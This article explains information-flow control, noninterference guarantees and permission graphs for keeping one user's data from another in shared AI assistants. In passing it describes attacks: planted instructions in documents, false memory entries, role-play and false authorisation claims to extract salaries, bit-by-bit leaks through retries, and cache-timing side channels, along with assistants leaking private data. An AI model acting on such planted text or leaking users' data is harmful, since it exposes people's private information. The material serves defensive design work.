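# Information-flow control and permission graphs for privacy in multi-user AI assistants

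## What a shared assistant is and how data passes between its users

A shared assistant is one AI system, built on a large language model, that serves several people and works with data belonging to more than one of them. It can answer one person's question with something it received from another, who may never have agreed to that. Information-flow control, a branch of computer security, addresses this kind of problem by tracking where data came from and deciding where the data, and anything derived from it, may go. Those decisions need a record of the permitted routes. One way to keep that record is a permission graph, which is a set of sources and destinations with an arrow from a source to a destination wherever data may pass that way.

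Researchers had already studied information-flow control for three decades when Sabelfeld and Myers published their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* in 2003. They designed their methods for ordinary programs, whose instructions an analyst can read line by line. A language model has no such instructions, which causes much of the difficulty in applying those methods to it.

Some office software now includes shared assistants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a version of the company's model Claude that joins a channel in the workplace chat program Slack. One Claude works with everybody in the channel, and any member can pick up a task where a colleague left it. OpenAI offers workspace agents, which a team can run in ChatGPT or Slack. It also tried group chats in ChatGPT, but nobody has been able to start or join one since 9 July 2026, according to its *Retiring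 group chats in ChatGPT*.

People also end up sharing assistants not designed for sharing. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found families and coworkers sharing one account, personal assistants writing to other people for their owners, and strangers whose separate sessions use the same cache. Of the 118 risk cases they collected, 31 came from companies and other organisations, more than from any other setting.

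### Ana, Ben and Carla

Take three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Carla, who share an assistant and a team channel. All three see whatever the assistant posts there. The assistant can reach three pieces of data, each with its own readers:

| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Project wiki | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| Ana's calendar | Ana |
| Ben's salary record | Ben and Carla |

Someone asks in the channel when the team can meet.

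Each of the three people is a principal, meaning a person, group or system in whose name someone holds data or takes an action. A source is where a piece of data came from, such as the wiki, the calendar, the salary record, a memory record, a tool that returns a result, or Ben when he types a message. A destination is whoever or whatever receives data the assistant sends, such as the channel, a private message to Carla, or a booking tool that it gives the guests' names.

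Sharing private data safely is harder with a group than with one person. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) points out that N recipients and K private facts make N × K pairs to check, and that disclosing a fact to even one person who may not have it is a leak. Most of the models it tested leaked more in groups than one to one. In the table above, three of the nine pairs are forbidden: Ben and Carla may not have the calendar, and Ana may not have the salary. The assistant therefore may not send either the calendar or the salary record to the channel, although it could discuss Ben's pay with Carla in private.

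The salary record is irrelevant to meeting times, so the assistant can leave it out, but it does need the calendar. Suppose Ana has a medical appointment on Thursday from ten to eleven. A good answer has to avoid that hour, so it depends on a source that two of its three readers are not allowed to see. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) splits such entries into the hour, which the scheduling task needs, and the reason, which it does not. On a strict reading of the table, even the hour is off limits, so someone with the right to release it, presumably Ana, has to give permission.

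### How the assistant assembles its context

A language model keeps no record of a conversation from one call to the next. Before each call the surrounding software gathers text from several places and gives the model all of it at once. This text is the context. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the step as

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here f is the model, p is the message that started the task, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of the assistant's actions so far in the task and their results, and Mₜ is its stored memory, which in this scheme includes the standing instructions. The output aₜ is either a message to someone or a call to a tool. The "~" means the model draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead it to reveal private information in one run and withhold it in another.

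To answer the meeting question, the software might first assemble a context from the standing instructions, the question, the recent messages in the channel and some notes from memory. The model then calls the calendar tool, which returns Ana's schedule for Thursday, including the title of her appointment. Next, the model searches the wiki for the project deadline and gets back a few passages. The software appends each result to the context as it arrives. When the model writes its reply, the context holds text from six sources, and any word of the reply may depend on any of them.

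The usual chat format doesn't separate an assistant's users from one another. It has one role for the system's instructions, one for "the user" and one for the assistant. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no separate roles for several users in any of the interfaces they evaluated, so they put all the users' messages in the single user role and marked who had written each one with "says", a colon or tags. All three kinds of marking are text in the context. The researchers also note that a shared assistant may see more than any one of its users does, so it has to decide what to tell each of them.

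A session is one continuous exchange with the assistant, after which the software normally clears the context. In Claude Tag, however, each thread has its own session, which resumes whenever somebody replies, and Anthropic keeps a transcript so that the assistant can continue where it left off. The session can draw on its thread, the channel's history, a search across the workspace, any tools an administrator has connected, and saved notes.

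### Routes from one user to another

Data passes between users most directly through the assistant's context. Suppose Ana lets the assistant read her calendar for a task in the team's thread. If the entries stay in the context, the assistant will write its next answer to Ben from text that includes them. In Claude Tag, a member can let the assistant use that member's own connections for a task, but requests from other people in the thread still run with only the channel's access. This rule covers new lookups, so text from earlier lookups needs a separate rule. Withdrawing information is also hard, because deleting a reply in Slack does not remove it from the transcript once the assistant has read it.

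An assistant's memory keeps data after a session ends. Anthropic organises Claude Tag's notes by channel, not by person. In a public channel, the assistant can also save workspace notes, which it then reads in every channel of the workspace. These notes stay shared even if the channel they came from later becomes private. OpenAI's workspace agents keep one memory per user in ChatGPT and one per channel in Slack. If a system keeps all users' entries in one store, a search on Ben's behalf can return one of Ana's entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers experiments that traced disclosures between users to this kind of shared store. Such disclosures can happen without anyone intending them. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how one user's information contaminates another user's task.

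The assistant also runs some tools with its own wide permissions. In a Slack channel, Claude acts through service accounts, which belong to the assistant and not to any employee, and Anthropic states that its access never changes with who is asking. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Slack, because Slack cannot pause a run to have each asker log in. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* makes a privacy argument for the arrangement, saying that without personal credentials a shared channel cannot become "a side door into someone's private documents".

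That works for documents only their owner can open, but less well for data the service account can open, which may include things that some members of the channel are not supposed to see. If the account in Ana's channel could open the payroll system, Ana could get Ben's salary by asking the assistant, and the payroll log would show a permitted lookup by the assistant. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Administrators can avoid the problem by connecting a channel only to data that every member may read, but then they have to check again each time somebody joins.

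Some systems give each person a separate agent and let the agents talk, so data can also pass between users through the agents' messages. Suppose Ben's agent asks Ana's agent about Thursday, and Ana's agent replies that she is at the doctor's until eleven. Ben's agent posts only "eleven or later" in the channel, but the reason is now in the context of an agent that works for Ben. A test that checks only the channel would miss this leak, so Gupta and colleagues check memory and the messages between agents as well as the final output.

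Software faults can leak one user's data to another without any involvement from the model. In March 2023, a bug in a library that ChatGPT's servers used to reach their cache let some users see titles from another active user's chat history. OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. Chen and colleagues describe a smaller case in which someone ran a single-user local application on a shared server, where two sessions used a cache that could not distinguish between them. Anthropic warns customers who host Claude Tag's sessions on their own machines that sessions sharing a container or a disk can read each other's transcripts, even across channels. Preventing these leaks requires ordinary isolation between users, which care over the model's wording cannot replace.

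### Why access control does not suffice

Access control is the set of rules on who may open a piece of data. Every office system has it, but making an assistant obey it doesn't control what the assistant does with the data after opening it. Sabelfeld and Myers note that access control restricts the release of information but not its later spread. To keep data confidential by access control alone, they argue, one would have to grant access only to programs that will never pass the data on improperly. Identifying those programs requires knowing how information flows inside them, which access control cannot establish.

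A language model is very different from such a program, because people use it to restate its input in other words. Suppose Carla asks the assistant in a private message what Ben earns. Carla is allowed to read Ben's salary record, so the check passes and the assistant answers. It also saves a note that the team's budget is tight because of Ben's recent raise. A week later, Ana asks in the channel whether there is money for a contractor, and the assistant replies that there is not much left after Ben's raise. Ana has now learned something from a record she isn't allowed to read, even though nobody opened a file without permission. A filter that searches for Ben's salary figure would not catch the leak, because the figure doesn't appear in the reply.

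Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data and to anything derived from it. In the example above, the note in memory would inherit the salary record's permitted readers, Ben and Carla, and the reply in the channel would inherit them from the note. The software could then detect that the channel includes Ana and hold the reply back. The hard part is keeping the restriction attached when a neural network paraphrases the data.

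A simpler alternative is to let the assistant open only what everyone in the channel may read. This works well for the wiki and keeps the salary record out without any tracking. However, the assistant then cannot answer the meeting question, because the other two cannot read Ana's calendar. Both designs need access control, but information-flow control is also needed when useful work combines data that different sets of people may read.

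### Which flows are appropriate

People deciding what the rules should be usually start from contextual integrity, the theory that privacy means information flowing as the norms of its social setting allow. Nissenbaum set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), an article on public surveillance, and AI researchers have since adopted it widely. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes.

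Gupta and colleagues give the example of an employee's medical appointment, which may properly be disclosed to the human resources department. If the employee is Ana, the five parameters are Ana as sender, Ana as subject, the department as recipient, medical information as the type, and confidentiality as the terms. If a colleague asks when Ana is free and learns of the appointment, the flow breaks the norm because the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the information is just as true and no more sensitive.

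A list of permitted readers specifies who may receive a fact, but not for what purpose. Carla may read Ben's salary record, but an assistant should not mention it in a private reply to her about meeting times. Gupta and colleagues therefore label every fact in their scenarios twice, once for whether the task calls for it and once for which people may have it. Human annotators agreed with the first kind of label in 86.5% of cases and with the second in 80.6%. That is good agreement for judgments about what is appropriate, but it leaves a fair number of cases where reasonable people differ and the software must still either disclose the fact or withhold it. Ruzzetti and colleagues avoid deciding which disclosures are appropriate by counting any disclosure of private information as a leak in their benchmark. This makes sense for a test but would be too strict for Ana, who probably wants the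 team to know that Thursday at ten won't work.

### Accidents and deliberate extraction

All of this can happen even when every user means well. In Gupta and colleagues' scenarios, all the users are cooperative and every task can be solved without revealing anything inappropriate, so any leak comes from the assistant's poor judgement about what to pass on. For example, if Ben asks about Thursday and the assistant tells him about Ana's doctor, he may well wish it had not.

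Someone who deliberately tries to extract data can choose the wording and try again. Yang and colleagues' multi-user benchmark has a model guard a salary database while an engineer and a director of human resources both question the model. It also includes attempts to get round the rules through false claims of authorisation and role-play. The attackers Siu and colleagues describe include outsiders who plant instructions in a web page, email or document that the assistant will later read, and people who get false entries into its memory and wait.

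A model's discretion with friendly users shows judgement, but it is weak evidence that the model would withhold information from someone on their twentieth attempt to get it. Suppose Ben writes in the channel that Ana has agreed to let him see her appointments. The login identifies Ben as the author, but the model has only his word that Ana agreed, unless the software around it keeps a record of what she allowed.

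## Noninterference and the weaker guarantees to choose from

We have to define a leak before we can protect Ana's calendar or test that protection. The strictest common definition comes from noninterference, the guarantee that changing one party's secret data changes nothing another party can observe. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference for computer systems in general. Most guarantees that researchers now offer for AI agents are weaker versions of it.

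### The definition from 1982

Goguen and Meseguer model a system as a machine with states. Users issue commands, commands may change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Let w be a sequence of commands from various users, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the system has carried out w. Take two groups of users, G and G′, and let P(w) be the sequence w with every command from G deleted. Then G does not interfere with G′ if

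out(w, u) = out(P(w), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In other words, the members of G′ see exactly what they would have seen if G had never touched the system.

This is far too strong for a team channel when applied to everything a person does, because Ana would interfere with Ben every time she posted a message. A finer version in the same paper deletes only some of G's commands. For the assistant, those would be Ana's edits to her calendar. She may write to Ben freely, but adding or moving an appointment must not change anything he sees.

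According to Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, the definition assumes that the system holds nothing sensitive at the start and that information enters only through commands. A calendar that Ana filled in before the team got its assistant doesn't fit that assumption. A later form of the definition compares two runs of the same program instead. Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, starts the program from two states, s₁ and s₂, that look the same to an observer at level ℓ. If the runs finish in states s₁′ and s₂′, those must look the same too:

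if s₁ =ℓ s₂, then s₁′ =ℓ s₂′

Here =ℓ means "equal in everything this observer may see".

In both of the assistant's runs, the wiki and the channel's history are the same, and Ben asks whether the team can meet on Tuesday. Only Ana's calendar differs. Her Tuesday is empty in one run and full in the other. If the assistant answers "Tuesday works" in the first and "Tuesday is full" in the second, it has broken the guarantee, because Ben has learned something about a calendar he isn't allowed to read. This is so even though the answer is true and doesn't mention the doctor.

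An assistant that satisfied noninterference would have to give Ben an answer that didn't depend on the calendar, such as "please ask Ana". A more useful answer requires declassification, a deliberate and authorised loosening of the restriction.

### Explicit and implicit flows

An explicit flow occurs when the assistant copies or transforms data into an output. If the assistant paraphrases a calendar entry by writing in the channel that Ana is at the doctor's until eleven, that is an explicit flow even if the message uses none of the entry's words.

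An implicit flow reveals information through the assistant's choice of action rather than the action's content. Suppose the assistant has two tools that take no text input. One confirms the team's usual Tuesday slot, and the other opens a poll for a different day. The assistant checks Ana's calendar and picks one. Neither action contains anything from the calendar, but when the poll appears, Ben can tell that Ana is busy.

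Refusals can reveal information in the same way. If the assistant discusses Wednesday but declines to discuss Tuesday, Ben can infer that it is withholding something about Tuesday. *Causality Laundering* (2026) addresses leakage through denied tool calls with a monitor that takes the denials into account. But the monitor's secrecy guarantee covers only direct flows of data because, according to the paper, tracking every implicit flow is impractical when the model's internal reasoning is opaque.

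Implicit flows are also awkward for ordinary software, because a monitor can miss something that didn't happen. The monitor tracks labels, which are tags on data that record the restrictions on its use. Suppose a program has a public note that Tuesday is possible, and changes it only if Ana's calendar is full. If the calendar is full, the monitor detects the change and labels the note as private. Otherwise the note stays unchanged and public, and the program can act on it in front of Ben, even though it now reveals that Ana has time. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports this flaw in CaMeL, a well-known defence for agents. Computer scientists had described the general problem in the 1970s.

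### Explicit secrecy

Many systems block only explicit flows. They use taint tracking, which passes labels along as a running system copies and combines data. Taint trackers were widely used, but it was largely unclear what security policy they enforced, so *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues) proposed a definition of what they achieve. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adopted that definition for FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks labels while an agent plans and calls tools.

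Let d be the stored data that the agent's tools read and write. Let g be the combined effect of the steps the agent took in one particular run, written as a function from the data before the run to the data after it. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run that starts from data d₁ and has effect g, and for all data d₂ that agrees with d₁ on everything public,

g(d₁) =L g(d₂)

where =L means agreement on the public data. The important point is that g stays fixed. One takes the steps from the first run and repeats them on the other data, without asking whether the agent would have chosen them there.

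If a step copied Ana's Tuesday entry into the channel, repeating it with a different calendar would put different text there, so the run would fail the test. The poll passes because repeating "open a poll" with an empty calendar produces the same poll, even though the assistant would have confirmed the usual slot if the calendar had been empty. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who can see the order of the tool calls may still learn something from the agent's decisions. Timing and the length of network packets are outside their model. The definition also treats the language model as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output.

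Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would be "too restrictive" for agents because it would essentially forbid any tool call that might write public data after any tool call that might have read secret data. After reading Ana's calendar, for example, the assistant could no longer post even the project deadline from the wiki. They add that web browsers and TaintDroid, a data tracker for phones, also settle for a guarantee weaker than noninterference.

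This is a good argument for an assistant with one running context, since anything the model does after reading the calendar may depend on it. But explicit secrecy doesn't let the assistant answer the meeting question either. In the simplest version of the tracking, text that the model writes with the calendar in its context inherits the calendar's label, so a check on the channel would also block "Tuesday is full". The advantage of the weaker guarantee is that the assistant can choose actions, such as the poll, based on private data.

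Costa and colleagues check their rules just before tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless. This is reasonable when the assistant has only one user, who is allowed to read everything it reads. A shared assistant has to check its replies too, and their design allows for that.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with its own tool on test scenarios. FIDES caught 17 of the 40 cases of implicit control flow, and the paper's tool caught 37. In one category of explicit flow, where the wording itself carried over, FIDES caught 29 of 30. This is the pattern one would expect from the definition. The comparison is imperfect evidence, though, because the numbers come from the makers of a competing tool and FIDES also missed 8 of 15 cases in another category of explicit flow.

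### When the model's output is random

Because a language model samples its output at random, two runs can produce different replies without a leak or identical replies despite one. The guarantee therefore has to be defined by comparing the probability distributions of the outputs.

Suppose the assistant proposes Wednesday in 70% of its replies when Ana's Tuesday is full, and in 50% when it is empty. Ben could get either reply with either calendar, but the replies still carry information. If he considered the two calendars equally likely beforehand, a single reply would let him guess correctly 60% of the time. With fifty independent replies, he would guess correctly more than 90% of the time.

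Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write the requirement as a limit on the distance between two distributions:

d(μ₀, μ₁) ≤ δ

μ₀ and μ₁ are the distributions of everything the agent sends out in two contexts that differ only in the secret, and the limit must hold for the worst choice of context and secrets. In the example, the distance is 0.2, the difference between 70% and 50%. The comparison covers the raw output, so the limit also applies when the agent paraphrases or encodes a secret. Li and colleagues use the formula as a standard and don't claim that their own system meets it. They also note that a finite number of observations cannot establish that the limit holds for every possible context. Paired-run tests can therefore give statistical evidence about an assistant, but they can't prove that it satisfies the guarantee.

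Someone also has to choose δ. A value that looks small for one reply may be too large when a colleague asks every morning.

### The LLMbda theorem

Garby and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by proving their guarantee. They designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved a probabilistic form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that write code and then run it. They checked the proofs by computer in the language Lean, and the theorems apply to the same Lean program that calls the model.

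Every value in LLMbda has a label, and every step of a program passes the labels on. The conversation with the model also has a label, which becomes more restrictive when private text enters. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, records which private data influenced the decision to carry out the current step. Code the model writes runs under the label of the conversation it came from, so a manipulated model cannot remove the restriction by writing a program.

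A program can also open a side conversation, ask the model about Ana's calendar there, and then discard that conversation. The answer is labelled private, while the main conversation stays public. This partly answers the complaint that noninterference is too restrictive. The assistant could still post the wiki deadline after consulting the calendar, provided the calendar did not affect whether or what it posted. It could not open the poll, because that choice depends on private data.

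When a step would break the rules, the interpreter stops the program. But whether it stops can depend on the secret, and Ben may notice that no reply came. The theorem is therefore termination-insensitive, meaning that private data may influence whether a program finishes but nothing else about its result. Chong gives the example of a program that passes a termination-insensitive definition even though it loops forever if a secret number is above zero and otherwise ends without printing anything.

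For random programs, the theorem compares two starting points that look the same to an observer. Each starting point gives a set of probabilities for the results the observer can see. A set may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the program never finishes. The theorem guarantees that the two sets are compatible, meaning that there is a third set, adding up to at most 1, that is at least as large as both of them for every result.

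For example, say that the assistant proposes Tuesday or Wednesday:

| Ana's calendar | Tuesday | Wednesday | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The larger figure for each reply is 0.5, and the two add up to 1, so the rows are compatible. If the assistant always replied, and proposed Wednesday with probability 0.7 when the calendar was full, the larger figures would be 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to 1.2, so the theorem rules out that assistant. When both programs always finish, the distributions must be identical. Otherwise the distance between them is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing, which is 0.1 in the table.

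Askarov, Hunt and colleagues warn in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that a missing reply can reveal more than a single yes-or-no answer. Garby and colleagues found a practical case in CaMeL, which retries failed programs in a loop outside its tracking. By observing whether each attempt failed, an attacker could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. LLMbda programs retry inside the language, where the tracking continues. Ben can still retry by hand, so an operator who wants to rely on the theorem should limit what Ben can learn from repeated failures.

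The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The probability of each model reply depends only on the conversation so far.
- All the data sources are inside the program. Garby and colleagues call this a limitation, because real tools interact with an outside world.
- Whoever writes the tools has labelled the sources correctly and put a check at every exit.

LLMbda also lets a program mark untrusted data as trusted, an operation called endorsement. A second theorem shows that endorsement doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

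Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is "weakest precisely where data and control are interchangeable". Data and control are often interchangeable in an agent, because the text the model reads helps determine what it does next. They add that leaks through control can be made efficient. One choice between a poll and a booking reveals one fact, but sixteen such choices can reveal any whole-number salary below 65,536. The objection matters most when someone is trying to steer the assistant. Among cooperative colleagues, an occasional revealing poll is probably tolerable, and the looser guarantee may be the better choice.

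An agent can still complete most of its tasks under the stricter tracking. Garby and colleagues tested their system on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Using GPT-5.2, and with no attack under way, it completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. Endorsement helped the system complete tasks, since forbidding it with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, reduced the completed runs from 36 to 30. These tasks mainly test whether untrusted text can trigger actions such as payments, so the results are weak evidence of how much less useful an agent would be to a team whose members may not read one another's data.

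### Timing and shared caches

All these guarantees depend on a list of what the observer can see. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their model's outputs included all the information users got from the system, and noted that people could presumably learn things in other ways. A covert channel is a route that nobody intended for communication, such as the time a program takes to run. Chong calls it a side channel when the adversary only observes it. Neither explicit secrecy nor the LLMbda theorem covers timing.

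Even people who don't use the assistant can exploit some side channels. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that someone watching encrypted network traffic can infer the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of packets in a streamed reply.

The prompt cache is another channel. A provider can save its servers' work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first piece of the reply without the cache and 32.8 with it, for a shared beginning of 2,119 tokens (the small units of text a model processes). If two customers share a cache, one of them can tell from the timing that somebody else recently sent a particular text.

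Providers have restricted cache sharing since researchers drew attention to this. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in late 2024 and detected caches shared among all users at seven. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept separate accounts apart when customers used them directly. This separation failed at all three when customers went through OpenRouter, a gateway that sent everyone's requests under its own account. The rate of detected cache hits between users ranged from 4.8% at OpenAI to 100% at Groq. Fahey found no sharing when customers supplied their own account keys.

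A shared assistant can resemble that gateway, since its operator may send both Ana's and Ben's requests through one account. The provider then has no way of knowing that it should separate them. It is less certain how much Ben could learn through a chat window, because these experiments used direct access to the models, whereas in a chat the assistant's software writes the beginning of each prompt and adds its own delays.

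Making a cached reply look as slow as an uncached one can still leak the cache hit, because the hit frees computing time that speeds up other requests. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) applies noninterference to everything a customer can observe, including when each piece of a reply arrives. On a server running at up to half its capacity, one probe was enough to tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with a measured advantage of at least 0.98, where 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty. The paper also proves that any benefit a customer can notice from other customers' cached text leaks information, so only the provider can keep the savings if nothing is to leak.

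Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate caches for groups that need isolation, with whichever software layer has the information about group boundaries setting them. In a shared assistant, that layer is the assistant's own software. Separate caches reduce reuse, but the standing instructions are the same for everybody and can stay shared. Addagada estimates that separating only the private remainder would keep about 93% of the benefit when 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are common to all users, and about 63% when 1,500 are.

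### Comparing the guarantees

An operator can combine protections, since separating caches doesn't depend on how the assistant tracks its text. For the calendars of colleagues who trust one another, explicit secrecy with checks on every reply may be enough. Salary records justify controlling the assistant's choices as well, because someone may make an effort to obtain them. The table shows how each guarantee applies to Ana's calendar before anyone authorises an exception.

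| Guarantee | What it rules out | What can still leak | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Any change in what Ben observes when only the calendar changes | Anything missing from the list of observations, often timing | The assistant cannot tell Ben that Tuesday is full, or act on it where he can see |
| Probabilistic noninterference within δ | Any shift larger than δ in the distribution of outputs | Smaller shifts, which add up over repeated questions | Almost the same as for noninterference if δ is small |
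| Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, as in LLMbda | Any influence on finished results, including through the choice of action | Whether the program finishes, and timing | The same answers are off limits, and some tasks stop midway |
| Explicit secrecy, as in FIDES | Copying or transforming calendar data into an output | Which actions the assistant takes and in what order, and timing | The assistant can choose between a poll and a booking, but cannot write Ben a reply based on the calendar |
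| Separate prompt caches | Learning from cache timing that another user sent a text | Anything in the replies themselves, and packet sizes | No answers are lost, but replies start later and cost more to produce where prompts overlap |

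## Drawing up the permission graph

All of these guarantees depend on a record of what each person may see. Noninterference protects Ana's calendar from Ben only if someone has recorded that Ben may not see it. A permission graph stores this record so that software can check it before the assistant sends anything.

### The data-isolation rule

Siu and colleagues define a source permission graph as

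G = (S, R)

S is the set of everything that can produce or receive data, including users, files, databases, tools and the assistant. R is a set of ordered pairs from S, and each pair is an arrow in the graph.

Their data-isolation rule applies when the assistant sends data somewhere. Call the data y, the set of sources it came from L(y), and the set of destinations D. The assistant may send y only if

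(s, d) ∈ R for every s in L(y) and every d in D

A single missing pair blocks the message. In the paper's example, a cooking assistant learns User A's grocery budget in one session and mentions it to User B in another. The source is User A, the destination is User B, and R contains no pair that lets A's budget go to B, so the reply breaks the rule. If the reply also drew on a public recipe site, L(y) would have two members, but the reply would still break the rule because R would still lack the pair for the budget.

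The framework specifies what the function L must return but not how to compute it, and tracing text that a language model wrote back to its sources is itself a hard problem.

A builder also has to decide how finely to divide the sources. In the grocery example, Siu and colleagues first give the source as User A and then, when they check the pair, as User A's budget. The second is more useful. If the source were the whole person, an arrow from Ana to Ben would let the assistant tell Ben everything Ana had ever told it, and without the arrow the assistant couldn't pass on even a greeting. A builder should therefore make a separate node for each kind of data that has its own readers.

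### Access edges and flow edges

The arrows in R are used in two ways. When Siu and colleagues introduce the graph, the pair (User A, A's calendar) means that A may open the calendar, so data travels against the arrow, from the calendar to A. In the data-isolation rule, (s, d) means that data may travel along the arrow, from s to d.

If a builder filled R with the first kind of pair and then applied the rule, the software would wrongly refuse some requests. Suppose Ana asks for her own appointments. The source is her calendar and the destination is Ana, so the software looks for (calendar, Ana). It finds only (Ana, calendar) and refuses. Reversing every arrow wouldn't solve this, because the definition covers permission to "access or influence", and influence includes writing. When Ana edits the wiki, data travels from her to the wiki.

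The builder needs two relations:

- **Access, A.** The pair (p, r) means that p may open or change r.
- **Flow, F.** The pair (s, d) means that data from s may go to d.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and recommends a similar separation. In the recommended design, one graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and another records where content came from and where it can flow. The software checks both graphs when an agent calls a tool.

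The framework has a second slip that should be corrected before it is turned into code. Siu and colleagues combine data isolation with three other conditions, which concern the user's objective, the usefulness of each action and the origin of the instructions. In the combined formula, x stands for the inputs that served as instructions, but the data-isolation part also uses x where it should refer to the data being sent.

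The difference matters when an authorised person asks for something improper. If Carla tells the assistant to post Ben's salary in the channel, the formula as written allows it, because the instruction came from Carla, whose messages may go to the channel. But the data came from the salary record, which may not go there. The paper also states the rule separately, and correctly, so a builder can use that version and give the outgoing data its own symbol, such as the y above.

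### The graph for Ana, Ben and Carla

The access relation has arrows from each colleague to the data they may read, and from the assistant to the wiki, the calendar and the salary record.

The flow relation has a row for each source and a column for each destination:

| Data from | Message to Ana | Message to Ben | Message to Carla | Team channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project wiki | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
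| Ana's calendar | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ben's salary record | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The three middle columns follow from the access relation, since anyone who may open a file may also receive its contents from the assistant. The channel delivers to all three people, so it gets a "yes" only where all three do.

Messages need rows too. The assistant may repeat in the channel what Ben writes there, but what he tells it in private should go only to him until he decides otherwise, which is the rule that was needed for User A's grocery budget.

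With this graph, the assistant still can't say when the team is free. Ana can change that by splitting her calendar into two nodes, one for her busy hours and one for everything else, and allowing the hours to go to the channel. The split works only if an ordinary program extracts the hours. If the model reads whole entries and writes down the hours, its text may also depend on the titles, so the software has to count both nodes as sources.

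### Why the assistant cannot be a relay

Putting the assistant in the middle of the flow graph would permit all five of the twelve combinations that the table above forbids. Because all the data passes through the assistant, the wiki, the calendar and the salary record would each have an arrow to it, and it would have an arrow to each person and to the channel. A route made of permitted steps is itself permitted, so every source could then reach every recipient, and the salary record could reach Ana.

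The same thing can happen through careless record-keeping. Siu and colleagues count the assistant as a source, and in their cooking example attribute the questions it writes to the assistant itself. If a builder did that for every reply, L(y) would contain only the assistant. The software would then check whether the assistant may post in the channel, and the check would always pass.

The flow relation should therefore run from original sources to final destinations and leave the assistant out. The software must also not infer new permissions by chaining arrows. Ana may see her calendar, and her messages may go to the channel, but those two permissions don't allow the assistant to post her calendar there. The graph restricts the assistant, not what people tell one another, so Ana can still tell the team about the doctor herself, and Carla can still tell Ana what Ben earns.

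Some tools pass on the data they receive, so the tool that the assistant calls may not be the final recipient. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email, which reveals its contents to both the email provider and the recipient. The paper's system, GAAP, runs a personal assistant and blocks any tool call that would disclose the user's data without permission. Each tool has a short description that identifies who will receive the data, such as the address in an email's "to" field. GAAP also logs past disclosures. If an airline has received the user's passport number, GAAP treats later replies from the airline as possibly containing it, unless the tool's description rules that out.

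### The confused deputy

An assistant with more access than Ana risks becoming a confused deputy, a problem computer scientists knew about long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. When a user entered the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing file.

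The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not indicate which it was using for each write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and presumably had none for the billing file.

Siu and colleagues describe the agent's version in terms of access. When Ana gets Ben's salary by asking the assistant, the access relation contains the pair (assistant, salary record) but not (Ana, salary record).

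A flow check would stop that reply, because salary data may not go to Ana. It wouldn't stop every misuse, though. Suppose Ana may send the payroll system her new address through the assistant. The flow from her messages to payroll is then open, and she could use it to have the assistant change Ben's bank details. An access check on Ana would prevent this. But an access check would not stop Carla from having Ben's salary posted in the channel, since Carla may open the record. So the software needs to make two checks:

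1. The person asking may open or change everything the assistant opens or changes for the request, or someone entitled to do so has delegated that right.
2. Every source of the outgoing data may go to every destination.

The meeting question requires delegation. Ben isn't allowed to open Ana's calendar, so a strict version of the first check would end the task. Ana can delegate by letting the assistant read her calendar for scheduling, no matter who asks. The second check still controls what the assistant may tell Ben afterwards.

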